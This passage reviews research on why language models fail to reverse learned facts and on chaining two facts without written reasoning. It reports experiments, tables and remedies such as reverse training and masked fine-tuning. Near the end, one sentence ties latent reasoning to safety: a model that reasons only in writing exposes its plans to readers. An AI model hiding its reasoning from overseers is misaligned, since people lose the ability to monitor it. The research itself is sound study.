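Diffusion language models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so training sometimes requires them to predict A from B. They write an answer the same way, by filling in blanks over several steps. If word order is the whole cause, they should reverse facts about as well as they recall them.

In the study of invented families, a diffusion version of the network showed almost no gap, with reverse accuracy about 4% higher than forward accuracy on average. The researchers treat this result as qualitative because their method for training diffusion models was immature, and they generally ran each experiment only once. The diffusion model was also trained on different data, three quarters of which was single sentences or partial paragraphs.

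He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, got a less favorable result with LLaDA, a pretrained diffusion model with 8 billion weights. They trained it on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B". They then fine-tuned separate versions, each to answer one form of question, and tested every version on four forms.

| Question form in fine-tuning | Who is A's parent? (answer: B) | Whose child is A? (answer: B) | Whose parent is B? (answer: A) | Who is B's child? (answer: A) |
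|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's parent is whom? | 92% | 24% | 25% | 47% |
| A is whose child? | 6% | 83% | 13% | 0% |
| B is whose parent? | 10% | 14% | 83% | 20% |
| B's child is whom? | 48% | 1% | 12% | 95% |

Word order can't explain the drop in the first row. "Whose child is A?" has the same answer as "Who is A's parent?" and gives the two people in the same order, but accuracy fell from 92% to 24%. The drop was just as large for "Whose parent is B?", which does reverse the order. He et al. conclude that the model had not learned how "parent" and "child" relate, and that this contributes to the reversal curse alongside one-sided training data.

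Overfitting to the question form is at least as plausible an explanation as word order. Every version did well on the form it was fine-tuned on and much worse on the others. The version fine-tuned on "B's child is whom?" correctly answered only 48% of the questions about A's parent, even though these match the statements in its earlier training. Fine-tuning one model on a mixture of question forms would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from training on a single form.

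He and colleagues also attribute 27% of the errors to names that the model broke into pieces because it filled in their tokens separately. This also hinders reversal, but it has nothing to do with the relation.

### Reading the direction of a relation in a sentence

Another way to test knowledge of inverses is to put the fact in the prompt, so that the model doesn't have to recall it. The prompted celebrity tests didn't test knowledge of inverses, because they required no inverse relation. In *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, Efeoglu and Paschke (2026) built a benchmark of 5,457 sentences covering 27 relation labels. One sentence mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and "his son Aage". The model has to choose the relation from one man to the other, and the options are "child", "father" and an unrelated relation.

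The researchers tested five open models with up to about 8 billion weights on two sets of sentences, one of them from a collection called FewRel. They scored the models with macro-F1, which gives rare relations as much influence as common ones. Random guessing would score about a third. On the FewRel sentences, when the question asked for the relation from what the benchmark defines as the first entity to the second, the best model scored 38% and the worst scored 1%. In the opposite direction, the best score was 67% and the worst was 2%. Averaged over the models and prompt versions, the difference between directions was statistically significant on FewRel, but on the other set it was significant only when the researchers replaced the names with placeholders.

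Scores of 1% or 2% are too low to be explained by ignorance alone. They suggest that some models interpreted the ambiguous phrase "the relation from X to Y" the opposite way from the answer key, or failed at the task for another reason. In the Bohr example, the key gives "child" as the relation from Aage to Niels. Some prompts also included definitions of the relations, in which "child" means that the subject has the object as a child. If Aage is the subject, the right answer under that definition is "father". One Qwen model's score in the second direction on FewRel rose from 3% to 70% when the prompt included definitions. Efeoglu and Paschke therefore show that small models handle direction unreliably in this format, but their results provide little evidence about whether the models know which relations are inverses, and none about recall from the weights.

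### Which end does the search start from?

In their tests on the fictional celebrities, Lin and colleagues asked both open and multiple-choice questions in each direction. These are the scores for Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, where guessing on multiple choice would give 25%:

| Order of the training sentence | Open: name to description | Open: description to name | Choice: name to description | Choice: description to name |
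|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 95.6 | 2.2 | 66.8 | 70.3 |
| Description first | 5.7 | 91.0 | 25.5 | 27.8 |

The order account predicts the open-question scores, but it doesn't obviously explain the near-chance multiple-choice scores on description-first facts.

Lin and colleagues attribute this to a "thinking bias", a tendency to start recalling facts from the names in the question. Names in the options then lead the model away from the description, the only starting point from which it can recall these facts. When four models wrote down facts before choosing an answer, the facts began with a name in 71% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. With 149 real celebrities and models without extra training, the range was 91% to 99.8%. The researchers also estimated how much each answer depended on the model's attention to different words, and found that names mattered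 more than descriptions in the middle and later layers.

Names are usually shorter than descriptions, which could make them easier to use. To test this, Lin and colleagues invented names averaging about 22 tokens, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". Multiple-choice accuracy was still 52% to 61% on name-first facts and 23% to 28% on description-first ones. Invented book titles and plots showed a similar pattern, with titles in place of names, so the effect isn't limited to people.

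The bias explains why the model tries to get from Uriah Hawthorne's name to his symphony, and the model fails because it was trained on the fact in only one order. Asking the models to write down a fact before answering raised accuracy on the description-first naming questions to between 42% and 48% in three of the four. That makes sense, since the facts they wrote sometimes began with the description.

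The bias may come from pretraining text. Lin and colleagues had a larger Llama model classify about 100,000 Wikipedia sentences containing people's names. A name was the subject in 77% of the valid sentences. This is a correlation, and nobody has trained a model on text with the opposite proportion to see whether the bias reverses.

More training did not remove the bias. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed near chance even when the model was trained for twenty passes through the description-first facts instead of three. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people helped with questions about those people but not about the original ones.

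Lin and colleagues also let the model attend in both directions and trained it to fill in hidden words. On name-first facts, the smaller Llama 2 model then named people from descriptions 92% of the time, up from 0.3%. On description-first facts, its multiple-choice scores stayed at about 25%, and it still produced the right description from a name only 5% of the time. The length of the descriptions may explain why it still recalled them poorly, since training that hides scattered words rarely requires a model to produce an entire description from a name alone.

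Lin and colleagues did not establish that leading commercial models have the bias. Calderon's later multiple-choice results can't settle whether they do, because web text probably states many of the tested facts in both orders.

### One person, two representations

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) propose that two weaknesses in how transformers represent concepts would produce the reversal curse. The binding problem is the long-standing question in cognitive science and neuroscience of how a system joins separate pieces of information into one object or idea.

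The first weakness is that a network may represent Daphne Barrington one way when it reads her name as the subject of a sentence and another way when it has to predict her name as the answer. What it learns about her in one role then doesn't carry over to the other. The toy model built from a table of scores is an extreme case, while the one that used a single vector for both roles avoided the problem.

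The other weakness is entanglement. The representations of different concepts overlap, so a training step that adds a fact about Barrington may disturb what the network has stored about someone else.

Wang and Sun built a model based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns to predict a vector that represents the missing part of its input, whereas a language model predicts the missing tokens. This can let the model use one representation of a concept for both reading and predicting it. Their model overcame the reversal curse without specialized data augmentation, such as rewriting the training text to state facts in reverse. This is good evidence that the failure isn't inevitable when facts appear in only one order. It is weaker evidence that binding is the cause, because a JEPA changes the training objective as well as the representation.

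Other work suggests that representation matters. Kim and colleagues found that training on family relations can produce a bilinear representation, in which a matrix M stands for a relation and the model scores a pair of people as aᵀMb, where a and b are their vectors. Swapping a and b and transposing M gives the same score, so one matrix can serve a relation and its inverse. Models with this structure were also more consistent when the researchers changed one stored fact and checked related ones.

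Ma and colleagues added identity statements to their training data, which link a person as an input to the same person as an output. This is roughly the kind of training data that the binding account implies would help. The results support that account only partly, because the plain statements worked in theory but not in Llama.

Coda-Forno and colleagues found that a model can answer in both directions without a unified representation of the fact. They examined models that had learned to reverse facts by filling in hidden words, and found that the internal activations just before the answer to a forward question were far from those just before the answer to its reverse. They then trained a simple classifier to recognize a fact and its reverse from the difference between their activations. In one kind of model, the classifier couldn't distinguish these pairs from pairs of unrelated facts.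 In the other, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same person.

The models seem to have stored two separate entries for each fact. The classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the test could have missed a more complicated link between the entries. The test also compared whole facts, whereas Wang and Sun's claim is about the people and things in them. A model could represent Barrington consistently and still store two entries about her film.

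### Telling the causes apart

Most of these causes can operate together. Training in one order can leave the reverse link unlearned. A preference for names then makes the model search from the wrong end, and a poorly learned inverse relation causes further errors. Order and binding may also be explanations of the same failure at different levels. The loss explains why training never directly strengthens the reverse link, and separate representations explain why strengthening the forward link doesn't help.

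If word order is the whole cause, the model has to be trained to predict A from B, whereas if the cause is binding, a shared representation of each entity could be enough for the model to reverse the fact without that training.

The most informative experiment would train two versions of Wang and Sun's model on the same one-directional facts with the same objective. One would use a shared representation for an entity as input and as target, and the other would use separate representations. If only the shared version could reverse facts, binding would be the better explanation, but if both could, the objective would be.

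The test should include symmetric relations, inverse pairs and relations that can't be reversed. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* warns about "over-reversal", where a model swaps A and B even though the original fact doesn't support the swap. Names and descriptions should also be the same length, so that the difficulty of producing a long answer isn't mistaken for a difference between directions.

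## Which changes in training remove the failure, and what do they show?

Several changes to training remove most of the failure. The reliable ones all make the model predict the first entity in a sentence from the text that follows it, which the next-token loss doesn't train it to do. This is good evidence that the training signal causes the failure, but much weaker evidence that a model can learn to reverse facts in general, because the model seems to need this practice on each fact separately.

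### Training on reversed text

The simplest remedy changes only the data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text twice, once as written and once in reverse, with the ordinary next-token loss. They compared several ways of reversing a text. Three of them would treat the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" as follows:

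- Word reversal flips every word, giving "Time Through Journey A of director the is Barrington Daphne".
- Entity-preserving reversal uses a separate program to find names and keeps the words of each name in order, giving "A Journey Through Time of director the is Daphne Barrington".
- Random segment reversal cuts the text into chunks of random length, up to a chosen maximum, and reverses the order of the chunks.

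The output isn't grammatical English, and the researchers describe it as a second language that the model learns alongside the normal one.

They first tested the method on invented pairs of entities named with random code words. The training data stated every pair in the forward direction and half of them in reverse as well. The test asked for the missing reversals:

| Training method | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
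|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random segments, up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments, up to five words | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Standard training failed even though the training data included half the pairs in both directions. Reversed text helped reliably only when it kept the words of a name in the order the model would later have to write them.

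An experiment on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies shows how narrow the learning is. Given all six attributes of a person, a model trained with entity-preserving reversal produced the full name 99.0% of the time, but the last name alone only 0.3% of the time. A model trained with word reversal scored 0.0% on full names and 99.3% on last names. Word reversal turns "Anya Briar Forger" into "Forger Briar Anya", so the model is trained to write "Forger" straight after the attributes. Entity-preserving reversal keeps the name in its original order, so the model is trained to write "Anya" there. Neither model could name a person from a birth date alone. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this to the reversed biographies, in which the name came after all the attributes together.

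On Berglund's fictional celebrities, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights scored 0% when tested in reverse on name-first facts. Training with entity-preserving reversal raised the score to 89.7%, and random-segment reversal with segments of up to 25 tokens raised it to 99.0%. Description-first facts were harder because the model had to produce a whole description. Entity-preserving reversal scored only 6% on these facts because it keeps names intact but scrambles descriptions. Random-segment reversal scored 70%, since its segments are often long enough to hold a description.

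### Why more data might not be enough

Golovneva and colleagues argue that the failure will persist however much text a model trains on, because of Zipf's law, under which a few items account for most mentions and many others appear rarely. Well-known facts appear many times in both orders, but a fact stated only once on the whole internet appears in only one. Adding text gives some rare facts a second mention, but it also brings in new facts that are mentioned only once. This affects common entities too, since a famous actor may have an obscure parent.

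This is an argument about how text is distributed, and they did not measure how many facts appear in only one order. They did test their method in pretraining, training one model with 1.4 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text and others on 1 trillion tokens in both directions, so that each model processed the same amount. When asked to name a celebrity given a parent's name, with ten attempts allowed, the ordinary model succeeded 3.9% of the time and the best reverse-trained model 10.4%, even though only 5% of the latter's reversed text kept names intact.

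The scores did improve, but they are very low, as we would expect from such a small model. Other abilities were only slightly worse. The model trained with random segments averaged 48.8% on standard benchmarks, compared with 49.4% for the ordinary model, which was trained on twice as many distinct texts.

### Changing what the model predicts

If the training objective causes the failure, changing it should help even when the text stays the same. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* tested this with GLM, a family of language models pretrained to fill in blanks. In this training, the model reads the text on both sides of a hidden span and then writes the span from left to right. The researchers could therefore fine-tune the same models on the name-first celebrities either to fill in blanks or to predict the next token.

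Llama does not support blank-filling, so a method called BICO adapts it during fine-tuning. BICO removes the causal mask, which lets tokens attend to later text, then hides 15% of the tokens and trains the model to restore them. Llama had never attended to later text, so its position signals for that text would have been unfamiliar. To avoid this, BICO treats a token three places ahead, for example, as if it were three places behind. About half of the training steps still use ordinary next-token prediction so that the model can still write normally.

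| Model | Training objective | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Next token | 69.3% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 2 billion weights | Blank-filling | 72.0% | 88.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Next token | 72.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM, 10 billion weights | Blank-filling | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | Next token | 67.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 7 billion weights | BICO | 69.7% | 68.3% |
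| Llama, 13 billion weights | Next token | 58.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama, 13 billion weights | BICO | 66.0% | 71.7% |

The two rows for each GLM model are the most informative because they share the same pretraining and fine-tuning facts. The gap between GLM and Llama, about 80% against 0%, could reflect many other differences between the models. The Llama adapted with BICO uses its normal causal mask at test time, so its improvement must come from what fine-tuning stored in the weights.

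BICO did not help with description-first facts. The right description became more probable after a name, but the model still hardly ever produced it. The researchers suggest that pretraining has taught the model that one person can have many descriptions, so it does not strongly favor any one of them. Masking 15% of the tokens also rarely hides a whole description. The gains on more practical tasks were small. Accuracy on reversed math problems rose from 5.3% to 6.5%. On a 100-phrase translation test, BICO scored 69%, compared with 63% for next-token training.

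### How much text to hide

Kitouni and colleagues give two reasons why hiding a fixed, small share of the tokens should work poorly. First, some words of a long name will usually still be visible, so the model can complete the name from those words without using the rest of the sentence. Second, a model that always sees 85% of a text is never trained to write a long passage from very little.

The remedy is to hide a random share of the tokens in each example, anywhere from none to all. On invented pairs of short token sequences, a model trained with a fixed share scored 21% forward and 22% in reverse, while one trained with a random share scored 100% in both directions. On biographies, a model trained with a random share named 68% of people from their birth dates, while one trained to predict the next token named 0%. The random-share model needed many times more passes through the data to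 learn this reverse direction than the forward one, perhaps because a random mask only occasionally hides the name and leaves the date visible.

A remedy might also work only by teaching the model that every relation goes both ways. To check this, Kitouni and colleagues trained models on chains of three entities, in which A points to B and B points to C. A model that treats the arrow as symmetric can't tell whether A or C follows B. Models trained on text with the entities in reverse order, and nothing to mark it as reversed, gave the wrong entity 44% of the time. When the researchers put markers around the reversed text, accuracy rose to 100%. Models trained with a random share of the text masked also scored 100%.

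### Why filling in a blank helps with a reversed question

When masked training hides the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", the model learns to predict the name from the film that follows it. A reverse question puts the film before the name, an order that no training example had. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* examines why the learning carries over from one order to the other.

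The analysis uses a transformer with one attention layer. The score it gives to answer A at a hidden position is a sum over the visible tokens:

score of A = Σ α(B) × Y[A, B], summing over each visible token B

Here α(B) is the share of attention that the hidden position gives to B, and Y[A, B] is a number in the weights that measures how strongly B suggests A, wherever B appears. In most current models, position affects the attention shares but not the content that attention copies, so Y is the same in both arrangements. Suppose the model trains on a sentence with A hidden and B visible once. The gradient then raises Y[A, B] in proportion to

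α(B) × (1 − P(A))

A reverse question uses the same Y[A, B], so part of the learning needed to answer it is already done. Next-token training on "A is B" raises Y[B, A] instead and leaves Y[A, B] unchanged, as the row for b1 stayed fixed in the toy table.

The model must also attend strongly enough to B when it answers the reverse question. The researchers proved that, under certain statistical assumptions, a token with a high attention score on one side of the blank tends to have a high score on the other side too. They don't claim that trained models satisfy these assumptions exactly.

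An experiment tested the theory by changing only how a one-layer model represents position. The training sequences had ten tokens, including one pair in a fixed order, and the test reversed that order.

| Model | Trained order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token model | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Masked, position added to each token's vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, rotary encoding (used in most current models) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
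| Masked, ALiBi (a simple penalty for distance) | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Adding position vectors to each token makes the copied content depend on where B was, so the stored link transfers poorly. With ALiBi, which changes every attention score by an amount that depends only on distance, the link transfers almost perfectly. The masked models all had the same objective, yet their reverse accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 99.8%, so the objective can't be the whole explanation. Even with ALiBi, the model learns only to use evidence in a new position, which is a smaller step than learning that one relation is the inverse of another. The researchers state that their theory doesn't cover inverse relations.

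Larger models show the same advantage. After fine-tuning on facts in one direction, the diffusion model LLaDA scored 44% to 48% on reverse questions about parents and children, and 82% on a set of general facts from the T-REx collection. Three next-token models, including the 2026 model Qwen 3.5, scored between 0% and 16% on the same tests.

### Masked training for ordinary language models

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, got the benefit without changing the model's architecture or its next-token loss. Each training example starts with a copy of a document in which a special token replaces between 5% and 95% of the tokens. An instruction then asks the model to restore the text, and the complete document follows as the answer. Only the answer counts toward the loss.

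If the damaged copy hides "Daphne Barrington" but leaves the film title visible, the title comes before the name in the context, so the next-token loss includes a term for predicting the name from the film. The masks are random, so the damaged copy is different each time the model trains on the document.

The table gives reverse scores for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and for LLaDA, which is about the same size. Each score is the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in the model's answer.

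| Facts | Llama, ordinary fine-tuning with paraphrases | Llama, masked fine-tuning | LLaDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, name first | 0.4% | 94.9% | 91.3% |
| Celebrities, description first | 7.1% | 92.3% | 79.0% |
| Biographies | 0.1% | 59.8% | 69.6% |
| Wikipedia articles on events of 2025 | 39.6% | 93.0% | 77.8% |

Masked fine-tuning and LLaDA got these scores without paraphrases. BICO had failed on the description-first facts, and a likely reason for the better result here is the wider range of masks, which sometimes hides an entire description.

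Two controls support the idea that the model learns by predicting hidden text. When Pan and colleagues replaced the damaged copy with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. When they left the copy undamaged, the model learned nothing, since it could copy the document from the prompt without storing the facts in its weights.

The Wikipedia articles also allowed a test of paraphrasing in realistic text. Ten paraphrases that kept the original order raised Llama's reverse score from 28% to 40%, while ten that changed the order raised it to 63%.

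These scores are somewhat optimistic, because Pan and colleagues chose the best point in each training run by its accuracy on the test questions. Their version of reverse training did far worse than Golovneva's, scoring 12.5% on the name-first celebrities. But that model scored only 64% in the trained direction and 11% on description-first facts, so it had not learned the facts well in either direction. Masked fine-tuning takes about twice the computation per step, since each document appears twice, though it needed fewer steps.

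### A diffusion model that still fails

LLaDA's high scores seem to contradict He and colleagues, who found that it did badly on any form of question that differed from its fine-tuning. The disagreement is clearer in their second dataset, on companies and their chief executives. They trained LLaDA on statements of the form "A's CEO is B" and then on the question "A's CEO is whom?" It scored 84% on "Who is A's CEO?" and 78% on "Whose company is A?", which asks for the same answer in different words. When the question gave the executive and asked for the company, it scored 0.3% to 0.4%.

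On companies, rewording the relation lowered the model's score by only six points, while reversing the order removed nearly all of it. On parents and children, rewording had been as damaging as reversing. So missing knowledge of inverse relations can't explain the failure on companies, although it may matter for some relations.

The second training stage probably explains much of the conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. In that stage, He and colleagues left the question visible and hid only the answer, for 50 passes through the data. Although LLaDA can fill in blanks anywhere, this stage trained it only to predict the executive from the company. Pan and colleagues hid tokens anywhere in the text and had no such stage.

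DiffER, the remedy that He and colleagues propose, hides whole names instead of separate tokens, adds reversed statements and questions for 200 of the facts, and adds 200 examples in which the model fills in the inverse relation. Their results don't support their conclusion that the method substantially alleviates the reversal curse. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 49.8% on "Who is B's child?", from 24.9% to 26.3% on "Whose parent is B?", and from about 0.3% to under 3% on questions that asked for a company. The 200 facts with reversed versions make up 13% of the 1,513 parent-child facts. If the test included them, the model could have gained this much from those facts alone.

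### Removing one prediction

All the successful remedies add several things at once, such as new word orders, bidirectional attention or more varied examples. Coda-Forno and colleagues isolated the part that matters by removing one prediction. They call the first entity in the training sentence the source and the second the target. They trained models with the usual masking, then repeated the training without ever masking the source.

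| Facts | Fill-in-the-blank model | Next-token model with masked fine-tuning | Either model, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-token invented facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense nouns | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first row comes from transformers trained from scratch. The others come from BERT, a 340-million-weight model pretrained to fill in blanks, and Google's Gemma 3, which has 4 billion weights. Gemma's lower scores show that masked fine-tuning doesn't always work as well as it did for Pan. BERT scored 86.4% with only 15% of tokens hidden, so hiding a fixed share can be enough for short names.

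The 0% column is the best evidence that reversal depends on predicting the source. The models still attended to the source and filled in other blanks in the same sentences. In masked fine-tuning, the source even appeared in the text that counted toward the loss, but the model could copy it from the damaged version. The model has to be trained to produce the source when it is missing from the input.

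That practice isn't always enough. On the three-token facts, the next-token model had some success when training hid only the source, but the fill-in-the-blank model succeeded reliably only when training hid the source at some times and the target at others.

Coda-Forno and colleagues also ran the opposite test. They trained a fill-in-the-blank model on forward facts without ever hiding the target, and it scored 0% when asked for the target in the ordinary forward direction. They point out that companies often fine-tune chatbots with a loss on the answers only, which may leave the chatbots unable to produce facts that appeared only in the questions. The second training stage used by He and colleagues also computes the loss only on the answers.

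### One stored fact or two?

Coda-Forno and colleagues based their conclusion that these models store two separate entries for each fact on two measurements. The first is the distance between two lists of numbers, the activations just before the answer to the forward question (*u*) and those just before the answer to the reverse question (*v*):

cosine distance = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The distance is 0 if the lists point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over 20 facts and compared the average with the distances between unrelated facts and between facts that shared a source or a relation. In the fill-in-the-blank model, they could also compare a fact with one word hidden to the same fact with that word visible, which shows how small the distance gets when the fact is the same.

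The large distance between the forward and reverse versions is weaker evidence of separate storage than it seems. The model is about to write B in one case and A in the other, so its activations would differ even if both answers came from a single stored fact.

The second measurement, a linear probe, is a better test because it can detect a consistent step between the two versions even if they are far apart. If models reversed facts by a general operation, the step from a fact to its reverse might have a recognizable direction, like the step from "man" to "woman" in word vectors. The researchers subtracted the activations for the reverse fact from those for the forward fact, and did the same for pairs of different facts. They then trained a logistic regression, a classifier with a straight boundary, to tell the two kinds of difference apart. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

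The probe confused reversals with unrelated facts in the next-token model with masked fine-tuning, and mainly with facts about the same source in the fill-in-the-blank model. This rules out only a linear link, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent nonlinear one could exist. The evidence about how the models index their entries is mixed. The distances suggest that the next-token model groups facts by source more strongly than the fill-in-the-blank model, but the probe suggests the opposite.

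Even with separate entries, the model has learned more than that two words go together. When prompted with the target in the wrong role, as in "glon are more dangerous than" after training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", it never answered "femp".

### Does training in both directions avoid the question?

Training on a reversed fact avoids the failure but doesn't test whether the model can infer that fact. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* raises this objection to data augmentation, arguing that it makes the model memorize reversed data and may leak the test answers into training. The same objection could be made to augmented fine-tuning, in which a model writes out the reversals in advance.

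BICO is only a partial exception. No text in its training data puts the description first, but its loss rewards predicting the name from the description, and Coda-Forno's ablation suggests that such methods work for this reason. The model still has to generalize by itself from one position and wording to another. The one-layer experiments show that this is a real step, since it can fail almost completely when the position encoding is wrong.

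The evidence so far suggests that the remedies don't teach reversal as a general skill, because practice on old facts hasn't made new ones easier to reverse. Golovneva's standard model failed on new facts after practicing on half the pairs, as did the transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on 19,800 reversible facts. Pretraining on reversed text didn't help with new facts either. With entity-preserving fine-tuning on the name-first celebrities, a model pretrained that way scored 78.3% in reverse, compared with 85.0% for a model that had processed the same number of tokens in the normal order.

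The objection matters less if the only goal is for a model to answer questions about new documents, because masked fine-tuning achieves that without anyone having to guess which reversals users will need.

The identity statements of Ma and colleagues and the joint-embedding design of Wang and Sun come closer to testing inference, because neither gives the model the reversed fact.

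## Can a model chain two facts held in its weights?

Language models can answer some two-hop questions without writing out the intermediate step, but they usually fail when they learned both facts separately through fine-tuning. One reason is that a transformer has a fixed sequence of layers, so once it has worked out the first fact, it must retrieve the second in the layers that remain. It can also fail because of the form in which it represents the intermediate result. Writing that result down avoids both problems.

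### Two lookups in one pass

Suppose a model has learned from separate documents that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" at once, it has to do two things in a single pass through its layers:

1. The earlier layers combine "Russ" and "spouse" to find Hay. The question doesn't contain the word "Hay", so this result exists only as a vector inside the network.
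2. The later layers combine that vector with "born" to find Showing.

Each layer has its own weights, and the layers run in order. When the model trained on "Hay was born in Showing", the name was in the text, so its vector was available from the first layer and the model could store the fact in early layers. In the two-hop question, the vector for Hay appears only partway through, after those layers have run, so the later layers need their own copy of the fact. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the depth-local storage problem in *DiscoLoop*.

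*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found substantial evidence that models carry out the first hop, but much less for the second. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues) found that models often identified the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first hop, but that the later layers did not use it. When the researchers copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and ran the rest of the network again, a method called back-patching, models could answer some questions they had got wrong. This suggests the bridge entity had been found too late. But both studies used facts from pretraining, so some correct answers may have been memorized.

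Zhu and colleagues proved a related result for a simplified model like the ones they used to study reversal. After training on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" separately, the model predicts each step with near certainty but still can't predict C directly from A.

### Fine-tuning on invented facts

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, fine-tuned models on 693 chains of invented facts like the one from Russ to Hay to Showing, with the two facts of each chain in separate documents. For 450 chains, the data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without the intermediate step, so the models could practice combining facts. With 30 paraphrases of each item, the fine-tuning data came to 68,580 question-answer pairs. The test used the two-hop questions about the other 243 chains.

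After fine-tuning, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights correctly answered all the single-fact questions, and most two-hop questions when it wrote out a chain of thought. When it had to answer two-hop questions immediately, it scored 0%. Throughout training, its loss on the right answers was almost the same as its loss on shuffled answers, so there was no sign of partial learning. Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o were also at chance without a chain of thought.

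Models did better when the two facts were not both learned from separate fine-tuning documents:

| Source of the two facts | Llama's two-hop accuracy without chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Separate fine-tuning documents | 0% |
| The same fine-tuning document | Above chance |
| The prompt, mixed with facts from ten other chains | Above chance |
| First fact from fine-tuning, second from pretraining | About 20% |

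The model may not be combining facts in the second row. If one document states both facts in order, training rewards the model for predicting "Showing" from text that mentions Russ, so it can learn a direct link from Russ to "Showing". Accuracy fell when the researchers put facts about three other people between the two facts, and reached chance with ten people, although the loss remained slightly better than chance.

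With both facts in the prompt, attention can look up each one in the text, so neither has to be stored at a particular depth. But Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that models tend to guess at random when the prompt contains distracting premises. Newer models can do much better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had a table in its prompt for each hop. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

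Balesni and colleagues also tried to repair the failure by forcing fine-tuning to store the first fact in earlier layers than the second, but the models still could not combine them. They also added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through the network. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones.

The first repair didn't help, which suggests that layer order isn't the only obstacle, assuming the repair stored the facts where the researchers intended. They suspect that the model represents Hay differently as an answer than as the subject of a lookup. Training on Russ's marriage teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", but the second hop needs Hay as an input. This resembles Wang and Sun's explanation of the reversal curse.

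### A change of conclusion

In the first version of their paper, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to reason latently over two facts. They later added the experiment in the last row of the table, changed the title to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, and concluded that models clearly can reason this way.

The new experiment taught Llama 3 invented facts about fictional people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala". It then asked about the language without naming it, for example in which year her favorite language was released. The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and answered about 65% of the questions about the real entities, so perfect combining would give about 65% on the two-hop questions. The model scored 20%, a little under a third of that. No pretraining text could have linked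 a fictional person to the release year of Scala, so the model must have combined the facts.

Recent models are better than older ones at chaining two facts they learned in pretraining. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested models on questions such as "Which element has the atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death?" Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly without a written chain of thought, compared with 9.7% for GPT-4. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so the test counted any reply that came with visible reasoning as wrong. Gemini scored 60% with the numbers from 1 to 300 written after the question, and 46% without them.

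The question matters for AI safety because a model that could reason only in writing would have to write down its plans, where people could read them. Balesni and colleagues caution that combining trivia may be a poor proxy for the reasoning that matters for safety, since an AI agent often has the relevant facts in its context.

### Training far past memorization

If a fact needs a second copy in the later layers, training has to push the model to store one. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied when this happens by training eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The researchers set aside 5% of these 40,000 facts and used the rest to build two-hop training examples, about 7.2 for each fact. The models also trained on the set-aside facts, but only as single facts.

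The models fitted the training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, they correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions built from the other 95% of the facts. When training continued for about 50 times as long, accuracy on these questions rose to nearly 100%. Such improvement long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. On questions built from the set-aside facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

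To see what had changed, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a vector from the middle of the network into the word the network would predict if that vector came from its last layer. They also swapped activations between questions to see which ones affected the answer. By layer 5 the network had identified the bridge entity, and layers 5 to 8 then looked up the second fact. The bridge entity was visible at layer 5 from the start of grokking, but at first it had little effect on the answer. The researchers infer that the model first memorized the answer to each two-hop training question and later learned to compute it.

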